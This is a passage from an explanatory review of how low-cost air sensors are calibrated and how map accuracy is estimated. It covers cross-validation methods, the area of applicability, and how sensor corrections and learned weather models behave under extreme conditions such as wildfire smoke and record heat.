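Real models usually mix the sensor's response with the local pattern, as those on the Italian street did. Tancev and Pascale proposed this explanation in 2020, when researchers had often reported the relocation problem without explaining it. They scrambled the values of one input at a time to see how much each model depended on it. The neural network depended mainly on the nitrogen dioxide sensor and humidity, and hardly at all on the carbon monoxide sensor, even though carbon monoxide was one of the gases it estimated.

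The linear regression and the random forest also relied on only a few of the sensors, and all three models had similar R² scores, from 0.83 to 0.86. Tancev and Pascale concluded that the problem was in the data and that a different algorithm would not solve it. They then examined published data from a parking lot and a semi-rural site. Gases and weather also varied together at these sites, but the correlations differed from site to site, so a model that relied on one site's correlations would be wrong at another.

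Their evidence is indirect, because they never moved a sensor. They also shuffled the hourly data before splitting it into training and test sets, so their scores are probably too high. They propose calibrating in a laboratory, where staff can vary each gas, the temperature and the humidity independently. They acknowledge that this is expensive and leave it to others to test whether it works.

Laboratory calibration can also fail to transfer to the field. When Nowack and colleagues tried the manufacturer's formula, which was based on laboratory measurements, its R² in the field was negative. Laboratory measurements may be more useful for covering combinations of conditions that the field co-location missed, as Tancev and Pascale also suggest.

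### Scores before and after a move

One of the London units had run at three sites, so Nowack and colleagues could fit a model at one site and test it at another. For nitrogen dioxide, they used the kerb of a fairly busy street and a traffic island in a six-lane road, where peaks were about 100 µg/m³ higher.

Models trained on the busier road did reasonably well on the quieter street. The random forest and the Gaussian process each had an R² above 0.6. Ridge regression detected 98% of the street's pollution episodes, but about half of its alarms were false.

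The corrections worked poorly after the move to the busier road. Ridge regression did best, with an R² of 0.53, but detected only 5% of the episodes there. The random forest had an R² of 0.36 and detected none, because it can't estimate levels above the highest in its training data. Ordinary linear regression failed in both directions, with R² values of 0.07 and −0.31.

Differences in pollution levels can't explain every failure. For PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across), the researchers chose training periods with similar peaks at the traffic island and at a car park in Essex. Models moved from the traffic island to the car park did almost as well as models trained at the car park. Models moved from the car park to the traffic island reached an R² of only about 0.5 at best, and the researchers could not say why. All of these transfers involved a single unit and a change of season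 as well as place.

*Leveraging Machine Learning Algorithms to Advance Low-Cost Air Sensor Calibration*, by Wang, Machida and colleagues, reports a harsher test. The researchers ran five low-cost sensor units beside a reference station in the Bronx, New York, for four weeks in August and September 2021. The units then spent months on municipal vehicles. From February to April 2022, the researchers mounted two of them on an electric research vehicle in Boston, next to research-grade instruments, and applied the calibration models from New York to their readings.

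The New York models failed in Boston. This table compares one-site scores with scores after a move for both cities:

| Pollutant and move | Trained and tested at one site | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide, busy London road to quieter street | 0.75 to 0.81 | Above 0.6 for the two non-linear methods |
| Nitrogen dioxide, quieter London street to busy road | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.53 at best |
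| PM10, London road to car park | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| PM10, car park to London road | 0.70 to 0.79 | About 0.5 at best |
| PM2.5, New York rooftop to Boston vehicle | Over 0.8 at best | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, New York rooftop to Boston vehicle | About 0.7 at best | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The one-site scores for London leave out ordinary linear regression. They are only an approximate baseline for the unit that moved, because the nitrogen dioxide scores are averages over 21 units and the PM10 scores come from a different unit.

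The American scores are squared correlations (r²), which measure only whether two series rise and fall together. A sensor that always reads double the true value still has an r² of 1. A score of 0.1 to 0.3 therefore means the sensors in Boston barely followed the ups and downs, whatever their offset. Wang and colleagues also report root mean squared errors for New York, mostly below 0.5 µg/m³ for PM2.5. Errors that small are hard to reconcile with an r² of about 0.8, given how much the reference readings varied, so r² is the safer guide.

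It is unclear how much of the loss came from the change of city, because other conditions also changed. The average temperature fell from 25.6 °C to 4.1 °C, the sensors had aged, the comparison instruments were different, and a moving vehicle passes many pollution sources within minutes. The result is still a useful warning for an operator who calibrates in summer and deploys on a vehicle in winter, since they would face most of these changes at once.

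### Leaving one sensor at the reference station

A two-step co-location addresses the difference in seasons. The operator leaves one low-cost unit at the reference station for the whole campaign while the others measure in the field. Before and after the campaign, the field units run beside that unit for a few days so that the operator can correct for differences between the units.

Frischmon and colleagues used this design to study pollution near oil and gas sites in South Los Angeles. One unit stayed with reference instruments from October 2023 to March 2024. The field units ran beside it for about five days before that period and ten days after it. The researchers then fitted a simple correction for each sensor in each field unit:

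x′ = β₀ + β₁x + β₂t

Here x is the field sensor's raw signal, t is the time since the start, and x′ is the signal the stationary unit would have given in the same air. Suppose a field sensor reads 4 mV higher than the stationary one at the start and 10 mV higher at the end. Halfway through, the correction subtracts 7 mV. The calibration model built at the reference station then converts x′ into a concentration.

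Earlier versions of this design also included temperature and humidity in the correction. Frischmon and colleagues left them out because the short side-by-side periods were warmer and more humid than the winter in between, so a weather correction fitted to those few days would have had to extrapolate to colder, drier air. Without these terms, they had to assume that every unit responds to the weather in the same way as the stationary one.

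Temperature and humidity at the reference station overlapped strongly with those at the field sites, which was the main aim of the design. At the reference station, the root mean squared error was about 40 to 50 ppb for total VOCs and 4 to 6 ppb for nitrogen dioxide. For BTEX, a group of VOCs that includes benzene, it was 1.25 to 1.75 ppb.

None of the eight calibration methods was best for every pollutant. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, best matched the peaks in total VOCs. Plain linear regression was among the best for BTEX, but the linear methods were the worst for nitrogen dioxide and estimated some negative concentrations.

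All eight methods tended to read too high in clean air and too low at the peaks. These errors largely cancelled out, so the average bias was near zero. An operator who wants to detect leaks or pollution episodes should therefore check the errors at the highest readings separately.

The field sites had no reference instruments, so Frischmon and colleagues could not measure the models' errors after the move. They could only compare the models' estimates with one another. Mean concentrations were similar, but at one site the tree-based models gave much lower BTEX peaks than most of the other models, and the researchers could not identify why. Even close agreement would have been weak evidence of accuracy, because all the models were trained on data from the same co-location and could share its errors.

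The mix of gases also adds uncertainty. The reference instrument calculated "total" VOCs as the sum of propane, butane and octane, but the low-cost sensors also react to many other compounds. The same sensor signal could therefore correspond to a different total at a site with a different mix.

### One model per sensor or one model for all

A separate model for each sensor can correct that unit's particular errors, but every unit needs time beside a reference instrument first. A single model for all sensors of a type can use data from many places and seasons, and an operator can apply it to a new unit immediately. Researchers at the US EPA published a formula of this kind in 2021 for PurpleAir particle sensors across the United States.

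Wang and colleagues tested how well a model fitted to one unit worked on the other four. For PM2.5, random forests and generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve to each input, transferred best. For nitrogen dioxide, linear regression transferred about as well as the more complex methods. How well a model transferred also depended on which unit supplied the training data, so a shared model based on a single unit may work poorly on others.

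These scores were again r², which can be high even when units read at very different levels. In New York, the two units that later went to Boston had raw PM2.5 medians of 2.8 and 3.6 µg/m³. After months of use, on the same vehicle in Boston, their medians were 5.4 and 0.5 µg/m³ and the comparison instrument's was 2.2, so no shared formula could have corrected both units.

Frischmon and colleagues likewise argue against a universal model, because their units' raw signals had different baselines and drifted differently. They did not measure how much worse a universal model would have done. Their method is a compromise, with one detailed model for the whole network and a small correction for each unit.

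Qian, Wynn and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Accuracy of Indoor Air Quality Sensors via Automated Machine Learning Calibration*, use a similar compromise. They put 20 AirGradient ONE and 20 AtmoCube particle sensors in a container with a reference instrument and filled the air with smoke from incense, cigarettes and frying. Five units of each type served as a shared standard. One model converted each remaining unit's readings to that standard, and another converted the standard to the reference scale. Software trained 30 candidate models for each conversion and kept the one with the lowest cross-validation error.

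| PM2.5 sensor | Range | Error before calibration | Error after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirGradient ONE | Below 50 µg/m³ | 7.3 µg/m³ | 4.0 µg/m³ |
| AirGradient ONE | Above 50 µg/m³ | 83.1 µg/m³ | 67.1 µg/m³ |
| AtmoCube | Below 50 µg/m³ | 12.4 µg/m³ | 7.5 µg/m³ |
| AtmoCube | Above 50 µg/m³ | 180.3 µg/m³ | 91.5 µg/m³ |

Qian and colleagues say in their summary that errors at high concentrations fell to single digits, but their detailed results, given as root mean squared errors, do not support that. The true performance may be worse still, because they split the readings at random. They argue that this was safe because the air was well mixed and the smoke episodes were interleaved, but a random split can put readings from the same episode into both the training and the test sets.

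With automated selection, an operator doesn't have to choose an algorithm by hand. But it doesn't show whether the winning model has learned the sensor's response or conditions particular to one container, because learning either lowers the error in that container. Qian and colleagues did not test the sensors in a home.

### Acceptance criteria

An assessor can compare a sensor's results with published criteria from the United States and Europe. In 2021, the EPA set voluntary targets for PM2.5 and ozone sensors used for purposes other than enforcing air quality law. Its basic field test uses at least three units and lasts at least 30 days at each of two sites with different climates. The agency added targets for nitrogen dioxide and other gases in 2024.

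The European technical specification CEN/TS 17660-1 (2021) sorts gas sensors into three classes by uncertainty, the margin around a reading that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Class 1 is the strictest, and Class 3 is for uses such as education and citizen science. EU Directive 2024/2881 sets separate uncertainty limits for the "indicative" measurements that low-cost sensors may supply.

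| Criterion | Applies to | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EPA target, PM2.5 | Daily averages | R² of at least 0.70, error of at most 7 µg/m³ or 30%, slope between 0.65 and 1.35 |
| EPA target, ozone | Hourly averages | R² of at least 0.80, error of at most 5 ppb, slope between 0.8 and 1.2 |
| CEN/TS 17660-1, nitrogen dioxide | Classes 1, 2 and 3 | Uncertainty of at most 25%, 75% and 200% |
| Directive 2024/2881, nitrogen dioxide, indicative | Hourly and daily averages | Uncertainty of at most 25% |
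| Directive 2024/2881, nitrogen dioxide, indicative | Annual averages | Uncertainty of at most 40% |

The slope in the EPA targets is the change in the sensor's reading for each unit of change in the reference. The EPA also limits the offset and the spread between sensors.

A calibration model that passes at one site may fail at another. The best PM2.5 models in New York exceeded the EPA's R² threshold of 0.70, but their R² was 0.3 or less in Boston. The EPA's requirement to test in two climates would make such a failure easier to catch, but an assessor still has to check whether either test site resembles the place where the sensor will be used.

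R² also depends on how widely pollution varied during the test. After calibration, Qian and colleagues' five standard AirGradient units had an R² of 0.97 over the whole range but only 0.69 below 50 µg/m³, where most of the readings lay. The researchers say that in cleaner air these units met criteria of R² ≥ 0.70 and an error of at most 7 µg/m³, but 0.69 is just below the R² threshold. The AtmoCube units reached an R² of 0.80, but their error of 7.4 µg/m³ was above the limit. Neither result counts as a formal EPA test, because the readings were not daily averages.

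The European percentages need similar care because they apply near the pollutant's legal limit. The hourly limit for nitrogen dioxide is 200 µg/m³, or about 105 ppb, and 25% of that is about 26 ppb. A sensor could meet this requirement and still be of little use on a street where the level ranges from 0 to 35 ppb.

An assessor should ask for each sensor's error at the concentrations people will act on, measured at a site and in a season that the model did not train on. If nobody has run this test, the operator can do so before deploying the sensors by fitting the model at one reference station and testing it at another.

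## Estimating accuracy in places without reference measurements

A pollution map gives values for thousands or millions of places, but only a few of them have a reference instrument. The map's makers usually have to estimate its accuracy from the same measurements they used to train the model, normally by cross-validation. They divide the training points into groups called folds, train the model on all but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has served as the test. The resulting score can be good or very poor depending on how they form the folds.

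### Why random test points flatter a map

Places close together tend to have similar air, soil and vegetation, a pattern statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Close neighbours in the training set therefore make random test points easier to predict, but most of the map may be much further from any training point.

In this invented example, three towns lie along a road and each has two nitrogen dioxide monitors. A crude model estimates the level anywhere on the road by copying the reading from the nearest monitor. The last two columns show its estimates when the tester leaves out one monitor at a time (random cross-validation with one point per fold) and when the tester leaves out a whole town. Levels are in µg/m³.

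| Monitor | Position on the road | Measured level | Estimate without this monitor | Estimate without this town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, first | 0 km | 40 | 42 | 20 |
| Town A, second | 1 km | 42 | 40 | 20 |
| Town B, first | 50 km | 20 | 22 | 42 |
| Town B, second | 51 km | 22 | 20 | 31 |
| Town C, first | 100 km | 31 | 29 | 22 |
| Town C, second | 101 km | 29 | 31 | 22 |

The average error is 2 µg/m³ in the first test, which measures error 1 km from a monitor, and 14.8 µg/m³ in the second, which measures it about 49 km away. An average spot on this road is about 12 km from the nearest monitor, so neither figure describes the map's overall accuracy.

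### The finding that started the dispute

A sophisticated model can end up doing something similar to copying the nearest monitor. Two well-known maps of forest carbon in the tropics had good test scores, yet they showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) argued in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* that the tests were flawed.

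One study calculated the above-ground biomass in about 60,000 squares, each 1 km wide, from forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five countries. It then trained a random forest to estimate biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 climate and terrain variables. In cross-validation with ten random folds, the model had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare.

Next they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each no more than 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² dropped to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the average biomass for every square would have produced an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

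A third test held out single squares and removed all training data within a chosen radius. R² was 0.50 with no exclusion zone, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km.

A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every distance. Ploton and colleagues also found that the 36 variables together could locate a square to within about 25 km. The full model was therefore probably inferring each square's rough location from climate and satellite data, then predicting a biomass similar to that of its neighbours. The common check for spatial patterns in a model's errors would not have revealed this, because the errors from the random test showed none.

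### Blocks, clusters and buffers

The simplest form of spatial cross-validation uses blocks. The modeller lays a grid over the area, puts all the points in each grid cell, or block, into the same fold, and holds out one fold at a time. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) applies this to norovirus levels at 152 sewage treatment sites, using ten folds and blocks about as wide as the distance over which norovirus levels resemble each other.

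Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) describe drawbacks of using a grid in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*. Test points near the edge of a block are still close to training points in the next block, and a block may combine unrelated places, such as the two banks of a river. Clusters based on the points' positions usually give more sensible boundaries. A buffer solves the edge problem by removing training points within a set distance of the test points.

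Modellers can also leave out a whole region, such as a country or a river basin. This most closely imitates using the model somewhere with no training data.

Mahoney and colleagues compared these methods on 100 simulated landscapes. Spatial methods generally estimated the model's performance better than random folds did, and holding out groups of neighbouring points with a buffer around them worked best. But they were measuring how well a model predicts independent data, which they distinguish from map accuracy, an average over the whole mapped area that includes places right beside the training points, where prediction is easier.

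### The objection that spatial tests are too pessimistic

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) based their objection on that distinction in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. Spatial cross-validation tests the model only at places far from its training data, so it overstates the error of a map that also includes nearby places. It can also remove every example of an environment from the training set and then test the model on that environment, even though the final model will have trained on it.

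They argue that the only sound method is a probability sample, which means drawing test locations at random from the whole mapped area, so that every location has a known chance of selection, and measuring the true value at each. In the example of the three towns, monitors would go at random positions along the road. Some would land close to existing monitors and some far away, in the same proportions as locations across the whole map, so spatial autocorrelation would not bias the estimate of average error.

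To test the argument, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, which let them calculate a model's real error everywhere. They drew 500 training points in each of three patterns (random, regular and clustered) and repeated this 500 times. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the random and regular patterns but underestimated the error for the clustered one. Both spatial methods overestimated the error for all three patterns, and the buffered method, which excluded training data within 350 km of each test point, did so severely.

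Both sides therefore agree that random folds overstate a map's accuracy when the training points are clustered, as they were in central Africa. Ploton and colleagues' R² of 0.53 was almost certainly too high for the map as a whole. Their 0.14 may be too low, since predictions for squares next to the inventoried forests should be more accurate than that.

Meyer and Pebesma (2022) replied in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*. They accept that a probability sample is ideal but find it hard to imagine anyone collecting one worldwide for something like soil organisms. None of the global maps they discuss had such a sample. The available data are concentrated in Europe and North America, and clustered within those continents around heavily studied places.

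The work needed to check a map at random locations depends on what the map shows. An analyst can often check a random pixel of a land-cover map against a detailed aerial photograph. For a pollution map, someone would have to run reference instruments in randomly chosen fields and back gardens for long enough to cover different seasons.

Meyer and Pebesma argue that, without such a sample, cross-validation should recreate the conditions under which the model predicts when it makes the map. That may be impossible if all the training points lie in one cluster, because the points are too close together to test predictions at longer distances. A few clusters allow such tests but provide little independent information about the errors at those distances.

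### Matching the test to the map

Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It chooses folds so that the distances between test and training points resemble those between the map and the training points:

1. Measure the distance from each location on the map to its nearest training point, and from each training point to its nearest neighbour.
2. If the training points are not significantly closer to each other than the map locations are to them, use random folds.
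3. Otherwise, group the training points into clusters in up to 100 ways, from coarse to fine, and merge the clusters into the desired number of folds.
4. For each grouping, measure how far each test point is from its nearest training point outside its own fold.
5. Keep the grouping whose distances best match those for the map.

The algorithm measures the mismatch with the Wasserstein statistic, W, which is the area between the cumulative curves of the two sets of distances. In the road example, W is about 11 km when the tester leaves out single monitors and about 37 km when they leave out towns. Regrouping the six monitors can't reduce W below 11 km, because no two of them are between 1 and 49 km apart.

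Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on a simulated map of the Iberian Peninsula with five patterns of training points. It gave reasonably reliable error estimates for all five, while random folds failed for the clustered patterns. Estimates of the map's accuracy tended to be worse when W was larger, so anyone judging a map should ask for W along with the score.

The choice of folds also affects which model the developer builds. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) show this in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, using plant species richness in South America. Their first model used 11 input variables and had an R² of 0.71 with random folds but 0.47 with distance-matched folds. When they used the matched folds to choose the inputs, they kept only five, and the matched-fold R² rose to 0.52. Random folds gave 0.71 for both models, so a developer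 using only random folds would not have seen the improvement.

A different approach keeps the test results but changes how much each one counts. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, calculate a weighted average:

estimated error = Σ wᵢLᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the error at test point i, such as the squared error, and wᵢ is that point's weight. The weights add up to 1 and make the test points match the mapped area in distance to the nearest training point and in environmental conditions. For example, if 40% of the map is more than 20 km from the nearest training point, test points that far away together get 40% of the weight.

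Data from *High-resolution Nitrogen Dioxide Maps Reveal Exposure Limit Breaches across Europe* (2026) show how much weights can matter. On 636 monitors that the model had not trained on, the root mean squared error was 8.89 µg/m³ at background sites, away from direct sources, and 14.53 µg/m³ at traffic sites. Suppose a test used equal numbers of readings from these two types of site, but only 5% of the mapped area was close to traffic. Root mean squared errors have to be squared before averaging:

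Equal weights: √(0.50 × 8.89² + 0.50 × 14.53²) ≈ 12.0 µg/m³

Weighted by area: √(0.95 × 8.89² + 0.05 × 14.53²) ≈ 9.3 µg/m³

In this case the unweighted test makes the map look worse than it is. Brenning and Suesse found this when they mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany, where standard cross-validation overstated the error because of where the monitors stood. The right weights also depend on the map's purpose. Someone using it to estimate people's exposure should weight by population instead of area, which would give roadside errors more influence.

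Weights can't make up for conditions absent from the test points, so Brenning and Suesse first vary the size of the buffer around those points to create a wide range of distances.

In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (May 2026) grouped distance matching and weighting under the name "prediction-domain adaptive evaluation". They argue that most maps lie between two extremes, one where training points cover the whole mapped area and one where the model has to work in an entirely new region. A suitable test should adapt to where a map lies between them.

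A repeat of the Amazon simulation used four arrangements of training points, with distance matching as the adaptive method. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for random, moderately clustered and strongly clustered points. When the model had to predict a new region, even the adaptive and spatial methods underestimated the error. Spatial blocks can therefore overstate the error within a sampled area but understate it in an unsampled one.

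Two of the three authors, Linnenbrink and Meyer, had helped develop the distance-matching method. The evidence also comes from simulations, where the true error is known everywhere, and real maps may have relationships that the simulations lack. The three authors agree with Wadoux and colleagues on the main principle, and describe every form of cross-validation as only a proxy for a probability sample.

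### The area of applicability

A single error figure can't show which parts of a map are unreliable. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) proposed the area of applicability, the area where the cross-validation error should hold on average. The method compares locations by the values of the model's input variables instead of by distance on the ground.

The method first standardises each input by subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by the input's importance in the model, so that differences in influential inputs count for more. The dissimilarity index of a location k is:

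DIₖ = dₖ / d̄

Here dₖ is the distance from location k to the nearest training point, measured in these weighted inputs, and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training points. An index of 0 means the location has the same inputs as a training point.

Suppose a nitrogen dioxide model has two inputs, daily traffic and elevation, with importance weights of 4 and 3. It has five training sites, and P and Q are locations on the map. All the values are invented.

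| Place | Vehicles per day | Elevation | Weighted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 10,000 | 100 m | (−4, −3) |
| Site 2 | 10,000 | 300 m | (−4, 3) |
| Site 3 | 30,000 | 100 m | (4, −3) |
| Site 4 | 30,000 | 300 m | (4, 3) |
| Site 5 | 20,000 | 200 m | (0, 0) |
| Location P | 25,000 | 250 m | (2, 1.5) |
| Location Q | 10,000 | 600 m | (−4, 12) |

The ten distances between pairs of training sites average 6.8. P is 2.5 from its nearest training site, so its index is 2.5 / 6.8, or 0.37. Q is 9 from its nearest training site, site 2, so its index is 9 / 6.8, or 1.32.

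To set the threshold, the modeller calculates an index for each training point from its distance to the nearest training point in a different fold, and takes the value that 95% of these indices do not exceed. If each site here is its own fold, every site is 5 from its nearest neighbour and has an index of 5 / 6.8, so the threshold is 0.74. This puts P inside the area of applicability and Q outside it.

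Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% level after 972 simulations, in which the average error inside the resulting area almost equalled the cross-validation error. In one simulation, with true values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the actual error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The simulated quantity depended closely on the inputs, and they expect the index to track errors less well when that relationship is weak. A high index means that cross-validation provides no evidence about an estimate's error, not that the estimate is wrong.

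The area of applicability depends on how the data are split into cross-validation folds. In another simulation, where the training points were clustered, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021 and spatial cross-validation gave 0.039. Each estimate was close to the true error within its own area of applicability, but the area for random cross-validation was considerably smaller. A low error from random cross-validation can therefore be roughly correct close to the training data but misleading as an estimate for the whole map.

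The index is calculated from only the inputs, so it can't detect concept drift. If cleaner vehicles halved the nitrogen dioxide from the same traffic, P's index would still be 0.37. The same problem arises if two regions have similar traffic and elevation but residents of one burn far more wood for heating.

The index doesn't detect plausible false inputs either. If someone changed P's traffic count from 25,000 to 12,000, its weighted inputs would become (−3.2, 1.5). P would then be only 1.7 from site 2 and its index would fall to 0.25, so the prediction there would look more reliable than it did with the true count. The index could also miss false reference readings at the training sites, because it doesn't compare measured outcomes.

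Because the dissimilarity index uses only the nearest training point, a single point can also bring a large set of unusual conditions into the area of applicability. Meyer, Milà and colleagues recommend also publishing the number of similar training points for each location.

### Choosing a method

The operator can start by comparing the distance from each training point to the nearest other training point with the distance from each map location to its nearest training point. If the map distances are much longer, cross-validation with random folds will probably overestimate the map's accuracy. All the hourly readings from one monitor should go into the same fold, since otherwise the model trains and tests at the same place. If the operator also uses cross-validation to choose the model's settings, the final score should come from a separate test set, split off beforehand in the same way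 as the folds.

| Training points | Method for estimating the map's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any arrangement, if the operator can afford new measurements at random locations | A probability sample of the mapped area |
| Spread randomly or evenly over the mapped area | Random cross-validation |
| Clustered, with gaps between the clusters | Distance matching or weighting, published with any remaining mismatch |
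| In several regions, but none in the region to be mapped | Leaving out whole regions, with the result treated as probably optimistic and the map limited to the area of applicability |
| All in one small area | No reliable figure for places outside it until someone takes measurements there |

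## Testing on conditions more extreme than the training data

Even if a sensor never leaves its calibration site, a wildfire or heatwave can push levels beyond anything in the model's training data. Cross-validation can't measure the error there because there are no examples to hold out. Some models can't output a value beyond their training range. Others can, but they are trained to forecast an average, which is milder than the extremes.

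### Why a random forest stops at its highest training value

A decision tree sorts the hours in its training data into groups by their inputs. It estimates the value for a new hour by averaging the reference values in the group that hour falls into. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so neither a single tree nor a random forest can produce an estimate above the highest reference value in the training data.

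In this invented example, a particle sensor reads twice the true PM2.5 level, and the co-location covered levels up to 80 µg/m³. The tree's top group holds two training hours, with raw readings of 140 and 160 µg/m³ and reference levels of 70 and 80 µg/m³. Every higher raw reading falls into the same group.

| True level | Raw reading | Forest estimate | Linear estimate (0.5 × raw) |
|---|---|---|---|
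| 70 | 140 | 75 | 70 |
| 80 | 160 | 75 | 80 |
| 300, sensor still reads double | 600 | 75 | 300 |
| 300, sensor now reads triple | 900 | 75 | 450 |

The forest gives the same estimate for a bad day in the city and for wildfire smoke almost four times as thick. An operator can spot this by plotting estimates against raw readings, because the estimates level off while the readings keep rising. The linear formula's estimates don't level off, but they are right only if the sensor responds to thick smoke as it did to the air during co-location.

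### Particle sensors in wildfire smoke

Real sensors respond differently in smoke. Most low-cost particle sensors shine light through the air and estimate the mass of particles from how much light they scatter, which also depends on the particles' size and composition.

*Field Evaluation of Low-Cost Particulate Matter Sensors for Measuring Wildfire Smoke* reviews the earlier tests. In Salt Lake City, a common sensing unit read 0.3 to 1.25 times the reference level for most of the year but over 1.5 times during wildfire smoke, although hourly levels reached only about 60 µg/m³. Another team found that five types of sensor responded linearly up to 150 µg/m³, but each type needed its own correction factor, even where two contained the same sensing unit. In a laboratory test with simulated smoke at up to 883 µg/m³, the ratio of the PurpleAir sensor's reading to the reference rose from about 1.5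 to 3.5 as the smoke concentration increased.

The simplest correction multiplies the raw reading by a fixed factor. *Wildfire Smoke Adjustment Factors for Low-Cost and Professional PM2.5 Monitors* gives 0.48 for PurpleAir sensors, based on the Camp Fire in northern California. Factors vary between fires and during a fire, but a single factor reduces the bias from roughly 100% to 20–30% or less. The laboratory ratios suggest larger errors in very thick smoke. If a sensor reads 3.5 times the true level, multiplying by 0.48 leaves the result 68% too high, so smoke at 300 µg/m³ would appear as 504 µg/m³.

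The EPA's national formula corrects raw PurpleAir PM2.5 readings using relative humidity. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021) developed it in *Development and Application of a United States wide correction for PM2.5 data* and found that raw readings were about 40% too high in most of the country. The formula reduced the root mean squared error from 8 to 3 µg/m³, and the AirNow Fire and Smoke Map, a public US website, adopted it. But the average reference level in their data was only 9 µg/m³, so the reduced error is weak evidence of the formula's accuracy in heavy smoke.

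Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*, extended the formula with data from public sensors near official monitors in the summer of 2020. They report that the raw response can become nonlinear above 300 µg/m³. In the published peer review, a reviewer noted that the older formula still holds at low levels, but high levels need a new fit that, surprisingly, doesn't depend on humidity. Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2024) later published a correction after finding an error in how they had calculated the extended line, so copies taken from the original paper's graph need rechecking.

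When a sensor has no correction for thick smoke, the operator can publish "above 80 µg/m³" instead of an exact value. The lower bound proposed for Delhi's missing Diwali readings uses the same idea.

### Why training on squared error mutes extremes

Weather models have a different problem, which can arise even when the training data contain many extremes. Suppose the same weather pattern has occurred 100 times. Five days later, the temperature in a town reached 36 °C in 70 cases, 41 °C in 20 and 44 °C in 10. The town's old record is 40 °C.

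A model that has to give one number, and that trains on squared error, does best by giving the mean:

0.7 × 36 + 0.2 × 41 + 0.1 × 44 = 37.8 °C

Statisticians call this the conditional mean, the average outcome given what the forecaster knows. Here it is the best possible forecast by squared error, but it never predicts a record, even though the record is broken 30 times out of 100. A single run of a traditional physics-based model instead simulates one way the weather could develop, so it will sometimes show 44 °C and sometimes 36 °C.

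### The finding that learned models fail on records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) is the first global assessment of learned models on such events. It compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, which each give one value per place and time, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

Records here are the highest and lowest values for each grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces with one fixed version of its model. In 2020, ERA5 values over land broke heat records in 162,751 cases, cold records in 32,991 and wind records in 53,345. Each case is one grid cell at one time.

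Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But HRES was better for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes). The results for 2018 were similar. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme training value, and expected probabilistic models trained on the same data to have similar trouble.

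In KIT's *Press Release 040/2026* (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models indispensable for the most extreme events. The release's proposed remedies include adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining learned models with physics-based ones.

### Why scoring only the record days misleads

The example of the town shows why growing errors don't prove there is a cap. On the 30 record days, the average temperature was 42 °C, so the perfect mean forecast of 37.8 °C was 4.2 degrees too low on average. On the ten days at 44 °C, it was 6.2 degrees too low. The forecast was the same throughout, but the tester first kept only days that turned out hotter than average, and then only the hottest of those. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens to any ideal mean forecast whenever the outcome is uncertain and could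 fall on either side of the threshold.

Scoring only those days also rewards exaggeration. Compare three forecasts for the same 100 days:

| Forecast issued every day | Typical error on the 30 record days | Typical error on all 100 days | Brier score | Threshold-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.8 °C | 4.4 °C | 2.9 °C | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 42 °C | 1.4 °C | 5.1 °C | 0.70 | 1.80 |
| 70% chance of 36 °C, 20% of 41 °C, 10% of 44 °C | Not a single value | Not a single value | 0.21 | 0.48 |

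The typical errors are root mean squared errors. A forecaster who predicts 42 °C every day scores very well on the record days, despite 70 false alarms. The last two columns include all days, and lower is better. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if a record was broken and 0 if not. A single-value forecast counts as a probability of 0 or 1.

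The threshold-weighted score, a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), also takes account of how far the temperature went past the record:

score = ∫ [F(z) − H(z)]² dz, over all temperatures z above the record

F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z. H(z) is 0 below the observed temperature and 1 at or above it. On a 36 °C day, the third forecast gives a 30% chance of exceeding any temperature between 40 and 41 °C and a 10% chance of exceeding any between 41 and 44 °C. Its score is therefore 0.3² × 1 + 0.1² × 3, or 0.12. The penalty for this false alarm is far smaller than for a confident one.

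Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma, and ran other tests. In one, they kept only cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, and HRES again did better. Choosing cases by the forecasts doesn't penalise a perfect mean forecast, so this result is better evidence than the growing errors.

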